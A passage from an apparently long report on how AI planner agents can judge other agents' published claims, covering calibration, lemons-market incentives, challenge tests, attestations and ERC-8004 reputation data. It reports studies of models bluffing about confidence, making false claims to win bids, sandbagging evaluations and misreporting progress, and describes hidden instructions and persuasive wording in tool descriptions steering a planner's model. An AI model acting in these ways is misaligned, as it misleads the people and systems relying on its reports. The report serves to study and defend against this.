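Here logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and σ converts the result back into a probability. Lowering β lowers every forecast, while a smaller α pulls forecasts towards the middle. With α = 1 and β = −1, for example, 0.95 becomes about 0.87. If an agent starts to fail more often than it forecasts, the updates gradually lower its estimates.

The method requires knowing which results were correct. Tests can establish that for software, but somebody has to read a contract to check it. Suppose Contract Checker's true reliability falls from 0.95 to 0.80, and the company investigates if it finds at least four errors in 20 checked contracts. It would notice the fall about 59% of the time, and would raise a false alarm in fewer than 2% of cases if reliability had stayed at 0.95. If the company checks only one contract in ten, Contract Checker will process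 200 contracts for every 20 checked.

The planner should give recent results more weight, because an overall average can hide a change of model. Suppose an agent gets 190 of 200 tasks right, then its provider switches to a new model that gets 16 of the next 20 right. That is 80% for the new model, but the overall average falls only from 95% to 93.6%, which would look like normal variation. If the provider announced the change, it would save the planner most of the work of detecting it. An expiry date on the agent's claimed accuracy would limit how long a stale figure stayed in use.

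### Which estimates are worth using

An agent's average confidence is nearly useless without a record of its past performance, because whether it overestimates or underestimates its ability depends on the model. For four of the six models in MarketBench, a planner would have done better using the average pass rate than the model's own forecasts. Raw estimates of token use were even worse, although a planner could correct them by multiplying by a known factor if an agent's error is stable.

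Agents seem to have some idea of which tasks are harder. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small Qwen2.5 models in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. It scored their estimates by AUROC, the probability that a random success gets a higher estimate than a random failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across different tasks, estimates from the first few steps scored about 0.83 for both models. But between attempts at the same task, estimates made before the first step scored only 0.53 and 0.40. In one test with randomness switched off, the smaller model gave exactly 0.50 before the first step for every task.

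These models are old and small, so the figures may not apply to current ones. Still, the results suggest that an agent should look at the work before estimating how well it can do it. For example, Contract Checker's estimate is probably more reliable after it has read the first few pages of a badly scanned contract than when it has only a one-line description.

Confidence that an agent expresses later in a job also needs evidence. In one run in *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, an agent reported that its work was "in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the method it was supposed to improve on. It had made its optimistic statements after changing code or starting jobs, without checking the results. A planner that monitors progress should therefore ask for test results instead of the agent's opinion.

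For the contract review, the best starting point is the agent's success rate on similar contracts, adjusted slightly for its own forecast if its past forecasts have shown positive skill. If the agent has no record, its answers about its set-up are more useful than its stated confidence, because the planner can check whether it has access to the policy database or can read a scanned page.

Underconfidence is harder for a planner to discover than overconfidence. An overconfident agent wins work and fails at some of it, so the planner soon sees the problem in its record. But when an underconfident agent wins little work, as GPT-5.2 did in the simulated auctions, the planner never collects the results it needs to judge the agent's ability. The planner can get those results only by giving such agents an occasional job, which takes the least extra effort on contracts that the company already plans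 to check by hand.

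## Deliberate overstatement and false descriptions

A provider that knows its agent's true success rate can still publish a higher one. Suppose Contract Checker gets 92% of contracts right, while a rival on a cheaper model gets 55%. The rival's provider can write "95% correct" on its card as easily as Contract Checker's provider can.

### Why free claims cannot separate good agents from bad

Mittal compares this situation to the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, which the economist George Akerlof analysed in 1970. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only for average quality. Owners of good cars then withdraw them, which lowers the average quality and the price further.

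Mittal's model has two types of provider, with reliabilities *r*_H (high) and *r*_L (low). Let *B*(ρ) be what a provider earns, through higher fees or more work, when planners believe its reliability is ρ. The gain from passing as reliable is

*g* = *B*(*r*_H) − *B*(*r*_L)

If earnings simply equal believed reliability, *g* in the example is 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37.

Suppose that claims are free and nobody checks them. Mittal proves by contradiction that no claim can then show which providers are good:

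1. Assume that planners trust providers that write "tested and reliable" more than providers that write "basic service".
2. Planners see only the words, so they would give the same higher trust to any provider that wrote "tested and reliable".
3. A provider that writes "basic service" could therefore earn more by changing its text, at no cost.
4. It would do so, which means the difference in trust cannot last.

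The same reasoning applies to any other pair of claims, including exact percentages, so planners can only treat all providers alike and expect the average reliability, λ*r*_H + (1 − λ)*r*_L, where λ is the share of good providers. If half are good, the average is 0.735. Contract Checker then earns 0.185 less than it would if planners knew the truth, and the rival earns 0.185 more.

Suppose each provider can pay κ to become reliable, for example by using a better model and testing more. One provider among many barely changes the average, so it earns 0.735 if it doesn't invest and 0.735 − κ if it does. No provider has a reason to invest, however small κ is. Once all of them have stopped investing, every agent's reliability is 0.55, and planners expect only that level.

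Good providers may also leave. If Contract Checker's provider could earn 0.80 by selling directly to law firms, it would leave a registry that pays 0.735, and the average would fall for the remaining providers.

Mittal illustrated the collapse with a simulation in which half the providers invested at the start. Within a few rounds, almost none were still investing, and reliability had fallen to 0.55. He chose the values 0.55 and 0.92 himself, so the simulation shows how the model behaves but does not measure a real market.

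The proof also covers honest mistakes, since a provider that wrongly believes its agent is reliable will publish the same card as a provider that lies.

### When lying stops paying

The model assumes that every provider gains from looking better, but whether it does depends on how the planner pays. Suppose each attempt costs the provider $0.20, a correct result earns a $1 fee, and a wrong result carries a $2 penalty. Contract Checker then earns about $0.56 per job on average, while the rival loses $0.55 and would do better to admit its weakness and avoid the work. These terms help only if the company can recognise a wrong result.

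Some providers may also refuse to lie, even when lying would be profitable. Suppose half are honest. An honest provider that hasn't invested must report a reliability of 0.55. If it invests, it can truthfully claim to be reliable, and planners who know that half of such claims are false will expect 0.735. Honest providers will therefore invest if it costs less than 0.185, and average reliability will settle at 0.735 instead of 0.55. If only a tenth are honest, they gain only 0.037 by investing, so there will be very little investment. In both cases planners can't tell who is lying, because every provider makes the same claim.

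The most doubtful assumption is that callers never learn from results. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) models a labour market in which each agent has a hidden ability and a reputation based on its past jobs. Reputation informs employers and gives agents a reason to behave well, but it is of little use for a new agent with no record.

Mittal gives a rough estimate of the discipline. If δ is the weight a provider gives to income one job later, and *p* is the chance per job that a caller catches it, lying costs it future income of about

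*p* × *g* × δ/(1 − δ)

Suppose δ is 0.95. The rival gets 45% of contracts wrong, so if the company checks one contract in ten, it will find an error in 4.5% of jobs. The expected loss is then 0.86*g*, and lying is still profitable. If the company checks one contract in five, the expected loss rises to 1.71*g*, and lying is no longer profitable.

This estimate makes the planner's task look easier than it is. Contract Checker also gets 8% of contracts wrong, so one error does not prove that a provider lied. A provider with a bad record may also be able to register again under a new name.

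The lemons argument therefore applies best to one-off purchases from unknown providers, for work that nobody checks. The problem is much smaller for a company that uses the same few agents every week. A planner that assembles a new team from an open registry for each job is close to the worst case.

### How trust can protect a bluffer

Even when buyers return and remember, honesty may not be an agent's best strategy. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that tells a user before each task whether it is likely to succeed. The user then either pays a fee to delegate the task or does it herself, which costs more but always works. She sees how well the agent performs only if she delegates.

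Some agents are honest, while the rest are strategic and care only about their fees, which they receive whether or not they succeed. Agents also differ in ability, which is how often a task is easy for them. The user does not know whether an agent is honest or how able it is, and she updates her beliefs about both after the first of two rounds.

In this game, honest reporting by strategic agents cannot be an equilibrium. If they all reported honestly, the user would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck. A strategic agent would then lose nothing by bluffing, so it would start to bluff.

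How much it bluffs depends on its patience and on how much the user trusts it. Let δ now be the weight the agent puts on the current fee, 1 − δ the weight on the next one, and *q* its chance of success on a hard task. For a user who trusts the agent enough to delegate after a confident report, but not after a doubtful one, there are three cases:

| User's trust | What costs the agent its next job | Agent bluffs on every hard task if |
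|---|---|---|
| Robust | Nothing, since her trust survives a failure | Always |
| Fragile | A failure | δ/(1 − δ) > 1 − *q* |
| Exposed | Delegation after a confident report, whatever the result | δ/(1 − δ) > 1 |

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task. In the fragile case, bluffing earns it the current fee for certain but loses it the next one with probability 0.8. The agent therefore bluffs on every hard task if it values the current fee at more than 0.8 times the next one. If it is more patient, it bluffs on only some hard tasks, but it never stops completely.

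The more the user believes in the agent's honesty, the closer she is to the robust case, because she attributes failures to bad luck, which protects an agent that is exploiting her trust. A planner that still treats a well-known provider as honest after every error has the same weakness.

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told the model its true chance of success, so that any false report came from the incentives. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Where the theory predicts that an agent will always bluff, the model bluffed 72% of the time. It seems to have been too cautious because it expected a confident report to win the job only 68% of the time, although the user was certain to delegate.

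A second test used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, and the model had to estimate its own chances of answering correctly. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82.2% and it got 72.6% right. The game's incentives doubled the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. Its confidence also became less informative. When it stated at least 90%, it was right 86.8% of the time outside the game but only 74.0% of the time in it.

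The researchers also calculated that, with the measured level of bluffing, a user who takes reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed would still suffer 71% of that loss, because the report no longer distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones well enough. A planner that uses past records to correct stated confidence would face the same limit, although it can correct honest overconfidence this way.

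These results come from one model and a game in which the agent never has to return its fee. If it had to refund the fee for wrong results, bluffing would be much less attractive.

### Wording that wins the work

A provider can gain work through assertive wording, without stating a false number. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a request and two tools that differed only in their descriptions. One description had an added sentence claiming that the tool was the most effective and asking models to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used that tool 7.5 times as often as the other, and Qwen2.5-7B used it 7.8 times as often. Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11 for both models. With the assertive wording, ten models correctly used the edited tool in an average of 81.8% of cases and the original in 7.3%.

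Other edits worked on only some models. When a tool's description called it actively maintained, GPT-4.1 used it 4.3 times as often as an otherwise identical tool, and Qwen used it 1.8 times as often. A claim that over 100,000 people trusted the tool increased its use by 29% with GPT-4.1 and by 1% with Qwen.

Newer models have similar weaknesses. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) fixed the hypotheses and analysis of the main tests in advance. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and 43 with GPT-5.4-mini. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, did no better than a single superlative. This is a problem for Mittal's proposal to have providers publish evidence, because a planner's model may give a named test and sample size no more weight than "world-class".

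An earlier, exploratory part of the same work tested five models on sales-heavy and neutral descriptions of the same tool. All five preferred the sales-heavy version, with rates ranging from 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 95% for DeepSeek-V3. A warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners changed only Claude's choices.

Praise in a tool's description is most harmful when it leads a model to choose a tool that can't do the task. GPT-5.4 nano and mini never picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise. But when a tool's numeric limit was too small for the task, praise raised the rate at which nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and the rate for mini from 0% to 21%. The worst results came from a task with a 300 MB file and a tool with a 5 MB limit, which nano chose half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. Contract Checker's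 page limit is also numeric, so a rival that accepts only 20 pages could be chosen to check a 40-page contract if its description included praise.

Registries can reduce the problem by putting limits in separate fields. These are the shares of trials in which nano chose the capable tool, when the other tool's limit was too small:

| Form of the limit | No praise | Praise for the unsuitable tool |
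|---|---|---|
| In a sentence | 84% | 49% |
| In a separate field | 88% | 75% |

Fields help mostly by making praise less effective, since without praise nano did nearly as well with ordinary sentences. Wang therefore also recommends hiding sales text from the model that chooses. The split by type of limit was not preregistered, and the preregistered results remain provisional until raters have judged the phrases without knowing their purpose.

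An honest provider can lose work for reasons unrelated to quality. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. When they renamed an email tool's input field from `to` to `recipient_id`, the models chose the renamed tool over an otherwise identical one in only 1% to 10% of trials. When the field was named `receiver`, they chose it in 35% to 51%. The models may have taken `recipient_id` to mean an internal number instead of an email address. They also tended to choose tools more often when the descriptions explained the inputs, which rewards providers for including useful information.

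A listing's position can affect a model's choice as much as praise in its description. In Wang's study, both GPT-5.4 models favoured the first of two identical listings by about 72 percentage points, while Claude preferred the second. *BiasBusters* (2025) also found that models chose unevenly among equivalent programming interfaces, and that rewording the system prompt changed which ones they favoured without removing the bias. A planner can randomise the order of its candidates with very little effort, so that neither the registry's ordering nor an early listing determines the result.

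All these experiments used tools, not A2A agents, but the results probably carry over, because a planner's model chooses between agents by reading similar text. Despite the bias, all five of Li and colleagues' models chose the right tool when a request required a feature that only one tool had, even when that tool came second. Wording seems to matter most when candidates are nearly equal, or when the model has to compare numbers to see the difference.

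### Borrowed names and hidden instructions

A provider can also lie about who it is. It might choose a name close to that of an established legal publisher, copy another agent's card, or claim a famous company as its developer. Tests by Faghih and colleagues suggest that a famous name can attract work. GPT-4.1 used a tool with Google listed as its developer 43% more often than an otherwise identical tool, although Qwen showed no preference. Checking the domain and signature would expose a copied card but not a look-alike name.

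A description may also contain instructions to the planner's model that are unrelated to describing the agent. The model reads descriptions and its owner's instructions as text in the same context, and may not distinguish between them. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers steered models through altered tool descriptions. Such an instruction could do more harm than praise does, because it may be written to obtain the company's data or change how the planner treats other agents. A planner can limit the risk by showing its model only the fields it needs and by giving the step that reads descriptions no access to the contract.

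### Hiding what an agent can do

A provider may have reasons to understate what its agent can do. If Contract Checker charges a flat fee, its provider earns less on badly scanned contracts, which cost more to process than clean ones. The provider could state that the agent reads only clean text, and leave the difficult work to others. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a related risk, in which agents choose easy tasks and avoid costly ones when capacity is short.

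A provider can also raise its agent's published success rate by stating narrower limits. In the earlier test of 200 contracts, Contract Checker got 95% right overall but 98% of the short ones. If its provider lists only short contracts, it can truthfully advertise 98%. The planner loses an option for long contracts but gets a more accurate description of how the agent performs on short ones, so this understatement may do more good than harm.

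In the Confidence Game, an agent that honestly reports low confidence on a hard task avoids a failure that the user would otherwise see. A strategic agent can also falsely report low confidence on an easy task, but only if the user takes a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one, which requires her to believe that fewer than half of agents are honest. The language model in the experiment reported low confidence on only 1.7% of easy tasks.

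Hiding a capability is more dangerous when the agent can use it without the planner's knowledge. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) lists undeclared side effects as one way a server's code can differ from its description. An example would be an extraction agent that also stores the contract elsewhere. Some agents may also deliberately do badly in tests. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that developers can train models to hide their abilities during evaluation. A provider could do this to avoid restrictions on agents with, say, strong hacking skills, and a test of ordinary competence would not detect it.

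### What agents claim when they compete

Ying and colleagues directly tested whether agents misstate their abilities in order to win work. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's job. Each bidder received a private profile of its true abilities, limits, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only the bids, and an auditor, which compared the bids with the profiles.

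In single bids, with no mention of deception in their instructions, six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions. The agents then reviewed a session and rewrote their own strategy once:

| Model | Bids won before | Bids won after | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% | 44% | 88% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% | 20% | 84% | 92% |
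| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 88% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 86% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 90% | 96% |

("False claims" is the share of sessions with at least one false claim.) The table only partly supports Ying and colleagues' conclusion that competition makes deception the winning strategy, because the agents were already making false claims in most sessions when they were losing nearly every bid. The revised bids had false claims in more of their turns, up from 64% to 78% for GPT-5, but they may also have been better in other ways. Agents explicitly permitted to deceive made false claims more often but did not clearly win more bids.

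Asking agents to be honest did not reliably reduce false claims. When the researchers guided the revision towards honesty, Gemini and Kimi made false claims in a smaller share of turns, but the number of false claims per session rose from about 3.7 under unguided revision to more than five.

The rates depend on GPT-4o's judgement, although the researchers report that it agreed closely with human raters. More importantly, the bidders' only goal was to be chosen, and they faced no refunds, penalties or lasting record. These conditions are very close to the ones Mittal describes, in which claims are free and unchecked. The experiment is good evidence that models will overstate their abilities under such conditions, but it can't show how often they would do so in a market where false claims cost money.

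Other experiments also suggest that the rules matter. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents misreported extensively under the Boston mechanism, a method of assigning places that can reward applicants for misstating their preferences. The agents misreported their preferences rather than their abilities, but the incentive is similar. In scheduling negotiations simulated in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an agent instructed to deceive its counterpart improved its outcome by 0.28 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the researchers asked for the deception, this result measures how well it works, not how often agents choose it.

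There is less evidence from software in actual use. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* examined 2,214 real servers with an automated checker and describes mismatches between text and code as widespread. Planners could encounter these false descriptions today, but they may not be deliberate, since a developer may have changed the code and forgotten to update the text. None of these studies documents a provider that won paid work with a deliberately false agent card. Few agent cards have been published, so providers have also had little opportunity to try this on an open market.

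## Checking a description before relying on it

A planner can check a questionable card in six ways. The cheapest checks cost a fraction of a cent but don't show whether the agent is competent. This table gives rough costs for the contract review, where agent A charges $5 per contract.

| Check | Cost | What a pass shows | Enough on its own when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid format | Under a cent | Software can read the card | Other software tests every result anyway |
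| Publisher's identity | Under a cent | Who published the card | The company already has its own evidence about that publisher |
| Ten challenge tasks | $50 in fees | The agent is probably not far worse than it claims | Mistakes are cheap and there are many jobs to come |
| Third-party attestation | $1,100 for 220 tasks, or $11 each for 100 buyers | A success rate on one kind of task | The tasks resemble the company's and the result is recent |
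| Record of past results | A reader's time, over months | How the agent did on real work | The company collected the record itself |
| Money at stake | A judge for disputes, and capital the provider cannot use | The provider is willing to bet on its agent | Errors are easy to prove and the bond covers the damage |

How far down the table to go depends on how serious a mistake would be. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a proposal for agent registries on a blockchain, calls for security proportional to the value at risk, with ordering a pizza at the low end and a medical diagnosis at the high end.

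### What the cheap checks rule out

A format check protects the planner from cards it would misread. It doesn't stop a bad provider, who can copy a valid card and change the name. It can also reject a good agent whose card follows a different version of the standard, so if a card fails, it is worth looking for another from the same provider before ruling out the agent.

Checking the publisher's domain and signature lets the planner identify who is responsible for the description and record results under that name, but it doesn't detect look-alike domains.

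Government work on agents has so far concentrated on identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. One of the initiative's three priorities is research on agent security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. NIST's concept paper from the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asks how a company should identify the agents on its systems. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper also asks how to issue, update and revoke their credentials.

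The paper drew more than 600 responses, and on 27 October NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a log it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't meet every principle, and its practice guide is still to come.

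These principles would help the company find out which agent sent a contract to the wrong place, but they don't cover whether Contract Checker can tell a supplier's duty from a buyer's. Google's planned support for ARD has a similar scope. According to *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*, Google's registry will verify that an agent is authentic and meets compliance standards such as HIPAA, the US rules on health data.

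### How many challenge tasks to set

A challenge task has a known answer, unlike the trial runs in AgentSearchBench. The company could use old supply contracts that its lawyers have already reviewed. If an agent with true reliability *r* has to get at least 8 of 10 right, it passes with probability

*P* = Σ C(10, *k*) *r*ᵏ (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 8, 9 and 10

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* tasks succeed. The next table gives the result for that test and two longer ones.

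| True reliability | 8 of 10 | 12 of 15 | 196 of 220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| 0.85 | 82% | 82% | 5% |
| 0.55 | 10% | 4% | Almost never |

Ten tasks are enough to reject most agents like the rival that gets 55% of contracts right, and with fifteen both kinds of error fall below 5%. But an agent with a reliability of 0.85 usually passes both tests. To distinguish 0.92 from 0.85 with a 5% chance of error either way, the planner needs about

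*n* = [1.645 × (√(0.92 × 0.08) + √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.92 − 0.85)]² ≈ 218

tasks. The difference between the two reliabilities is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of tasks.

The share of passing agents that are good also depends on the mix of agents tested. If half the agents in a registry are good, with a reliability of 0.92, and half are weak, with a reliability of 0.55, about 91% of those that get at least 8 of 10 tasks right are good. If only one in ten is good, the share falls to 52%, because almost as many weak agents pass by luck as good agents pass. A planner searching an open registry should therefore set a longer test than one choosing from a list that its staff have already filtered.

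The planner can save money by stopping a test as soon as the result is certain. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10, an agent fails at its third failure, so testing an agent that succeeds on 55% of tasks takes only 6.3 tasks on average.

A provider can beat a challenge in several ways. It can enter the same weak agent under ten names, for about a 65% chance that at least one passes. It can memorise the answers if the company reuses its contracts. It can also detect the test and send its tasks to a better model or a person.

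*aCAPTCHA* (2026) guards against memorised answers by writing a new challenge for every session, using a public procedure. Its test is meant only to establish that the other party is an AI agent, but the company could do something similar by changing the parties, dates and duties in old contracts and updating the answers to match. To make a test harder to detect, the company could mix the altered contracts with ordinary work and never label them.

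*TessIndex* (2026) proposes a registry that lists an agent as "Verified" only after it completes an example task with outputs that satisfy published rules. The registry also requires evidence from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which code it is running. These checks can show that an agent's software is intact and produces the required proofs. They are much weaker evidence of its success rate, since an agent with a reliability of 0.55 would still pass a single example task more often than not.

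### What a test is worth for one job

Whether the company should test a description depends on what it would do with the result. In the team example, A and C are worth $22.58 per contract if A's description is accurate, but only $7.69 if A's true reliability is 0.70. The alternative team of D, B and E is worth $17.24. Suppose there is a one in five chance that A's description overstates its reliability.

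Without a test, the company should still hire A and C, because their expected worth is

0.8 × $22.58 + 0.2 × $7.69 = $19.60

A perfect test would let it switch to the other team whenever A was overstating, which gives

0.8 × $22.58 + 0.2 × $17.24 = $21.51

The difference, $1.91, is the most the company should pay for any test of A before a single job. Even one challenge contract costs $5, so for a single job the company should skip the test and accept the risk.

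More doubt about A doesn't change this conclusion. A perfect test is worth at most $3.42, when the chance of overstatement is about 36% and the two teams look equally good. Above 36%, the company would choose D, B and E without a test, so the test changes its choice only if it shows that A's description isn't overstated.

Testing can be worth the cost if the company has many contracts. Ten challenge contracts cost $50 and produce twenty results, because each tests both translation and extraction. If the results are independent and the pass mark is 17, A passes 98% of the time when its description is accurate and 11% of the time when it is overstated. After subtracting the loss from wrongly rejecting a good agent, the test is worth about $1.64 per later contract, so it pays for itself after 31 contracts.

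These figures leave out two things. The company would learn something about A from the work itself, which makes the test less valuable. But a wrong review might cost the company $100 instead of merely being useless, and then overstatement by A would do far more damage. With that loss included, the value of a perfect test rises to $6.68 per contract, and a few challenge tasks could be worthwhile even for a short series of jobs.

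### One test for many buyers

A test of 220 contracts would cost $1,100 in fees, so 100 companies that each ran it would spend $110,000 to get the same information. With an attestation, one tester runs the test once and signs the result, and the companies split the fees at $11 each. A buyer that gains $1.91 per contract recovers its share after six contracts.

Such a statement usually takes the form of a verifiable credential, which an issuer signs and the agent can show to anyone. A sample credential in *AgentDID* (2026) gives an agent an overall score of 0.785 out of 1 on the AgentBench benchmark, with separate scores for planning, tool use, work in an operating system and lateral thinking. It also includes the address of a full report and a hash of the test data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.

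The hash lets a buyer confirm which data the issuer says it used. But the overall score is the average of the four others, none of which involves contracts. The sample also omits the number of tasks and the version of the agent's model. The company would have to look in the full report for those, and might well find that the credential was irrelevant to its job.

An accurate attestation helps only if it affects which agent is chosen. In the EAIR experiment, even with a registry of attested capabilities, the orchestrator picked a reviewer that had no access to the policy in about half its runs. A planner could avoid this by making a suitable attestation a hard constraint instead of just adding it to the model's prompt.

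### Who tests the testers

Somebody has to pay the attester, and if providers pay, it may lose customers by giving them failing results. To address this, Mittal proposes that an attester work like a notary. It would name a public test, publish a record of what happened and let anybody repeat the work. He borrows the idea from Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, which makes false certificates easier to detect after they are issued.

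Buyers can share the cost of repeating a test. If ten buyers each rerun a different 22 of the 220 contracts, they repeat the whole test for $110 each. They should compare success rates rather than exact answers, because a language model may word its answer differently each time. A lower rate on the second run could also mean the provider has changed the model since the first.

Buyers can also judge an attester by how the agents it approved perform on the buyers' own jobs, even with few results per agent. Suppose an attester has approved eleven agents at 0.92, and a buyer has checked twenty results from each. Twenty results are too few to judge one agent precisely, but all 220 together are enough to show whether the attester's agents usually reach 0.92 or only 0.85.

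Mittal adds that attesters could post a bond, which a buyer would receive if a rerun showed that the attested results were inflated. His design also works without honest attesters, since a buyer who trusts none of them can go back to setting challenge tasks.

He concedes that a provider and an attester can profit by colluding until buyers have collected enough results. An attester can also choose a test that suits its client. If it tests Contract Checker only on short contracts, every number in its report may be correct, and any rerun will confirm them. When the test data must stay secret, as real supply contracts often do, outsiders can't repeat the test and have to trust the attester.

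### When the evidence expires

This evidence describes the agent as it was on the day of the test. Mittal proposes that descriptors and attestations have a fixed lifetime, such as thirty days, after which planners discount them or check again. Mittal also proposes that a change of model immediately invalidate earlier evidence.

The second rule depends on somebody reporting the change, because the language model isn't part of an agent's signature under either A2A or ERC-8004. A developer raised this objection in the discussion thread on *ERC-8004*. If the provider doesn't report the change, the fixed lifetime still limits how long the old result stays in use. With a thirty-day lifetime and a change at a random moment, that is another fifteen days on average.

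Giving test results a shorter lifetime costs more because the test must be repeated more often. Repeating the $1,100 test every month costs $13,200 a year, or $132 for each of 100 buyers. If the test is worth $1.91 per contract, a buyer needs about 70 contracts a year to justify that. Repeating it every three months costs each buyer $44 a year, which 24 contracts would cover. A cheaper arrangement is to repeat fifteen tasks every month, which would reveal a collapse in performance, and run the full test only when a change of model is announced.

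Evidence from a trusted execution environment could reveal an unannounced change if the provider runs the model on its own protected hardware. It probably helps less when the agent calls another firm's model over the internet, because the evidence then covers only the provider's own code.

Revoking an attestation early is harder. The 2026 survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* lists one-shot tests and weak revocation across platforms among the limitations of existing safeguards. If an attester withdraws its approval of Contract Checker on one marketplace, a planner on another may keep accepting the old credential until it expires.

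### A record of past results

Real jobs can be better evidence than challenge tasks, because they are the work the company needs and the agent has no separate test to detect. The company's own record of these jobs is the hardest evidence to manipulate. It only has to store the kind of task, the date, the model version if known, and whether somebody checked the result, since unchecked results shouldn't count as successes.

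A provider can still inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes this problem and recommends replacing a single score with a portfolio of signed credentials for specific kinds of work. For the contract review, that means separate credentials for long and short contracts.

Sharing records between companies would give newcomers more to go on, but a provider might escape a bad record by changing its identity. If it can register a new name for a few cents, the most it can lose from a bad record is that fee plus whatever newcomers lose by being unknown. Planners then have to treat all newcomers with suspicion, which harms the honest ones.

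Ranking agents by their track records favors established ones. Suppose a planner ranks agents by the lowest reliability that their record supports with 95% confidence. An agent with 930 successes in 1,000 jobs scores about 0.917. A newcomer with 20 successes in 20 jobs scores only 0.861, even if its true reliability is 0.99, and it needs about 35 successes in a row to move ahead. If planners always hire the top agent, the newcomer will never get those 35 jobs. Challenge tasks let it build a record without being hired first.

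### What the ERC-8004 registries contain

The largest trial of a shared record is ERC-8004, whose contracts went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. It has an identity registry that links each agent to a file describing it, a reputation registry for feedback from clients, and a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses all the data in the first two registries up to 13 May, on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base.

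They found no validation registry operating on any of the three. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also omits the registry because it was not yet meaningfully populated. The other two parts of the design had therefore grown without the part meant to check whether agents do good work.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
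| Valid file with at least one service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the 173,000 registrations are placeholders. Xiong and colleagues call the service addresses in the second row "live" in one place and only "declared" in another, so the share of agents that would answer a request may be even lower.

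The contract lets any account rate an agent except those of the agent's owner and operator, but the owner can get around this by opening a second account. An earlier draft on Ethereum's *ERC-8004* page required the agent to authorise each reviewer in advance and limited scores to 0–100. The deployed version has neither rule. Dropping the authorisation makes fake reviews easier, although keeping it would have let agents refuse reviewers who were likely to complain.

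Without limits on the score, one review can outweigh all the others. The most-rated agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Some reviewers also rate out of 5 and others out of 100 under the same label, and some entries under other labels are revenues in dollars.

The figures on coordinated reviewers are less certain. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from a common source. This can identify one person with many accounts (a Sybil attack), but it might also flag unrelated customers of the same exchange if exchanges are not excluded as sources. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BSC.

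Even so, these review scores are nearly useless to a planner because almost no review shows that its author ever used the agent. On Base, where payment records allowed a separate check, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the kind that agents there usually accept.

The study proposes mostly simple repairs. The registry could use the median instead of the mean, fix a scale for each label, limit each reviewer's influence and require proof of a payment or task. With a median, an attacker has to supply about half the reviews to control the result. Proof of payment would help less against a provider that hires its own agent through a second account, because it pays itself and loses only the transaction fees. Limiting the combined influence of accounts funded from the same source would make this tactic harder.

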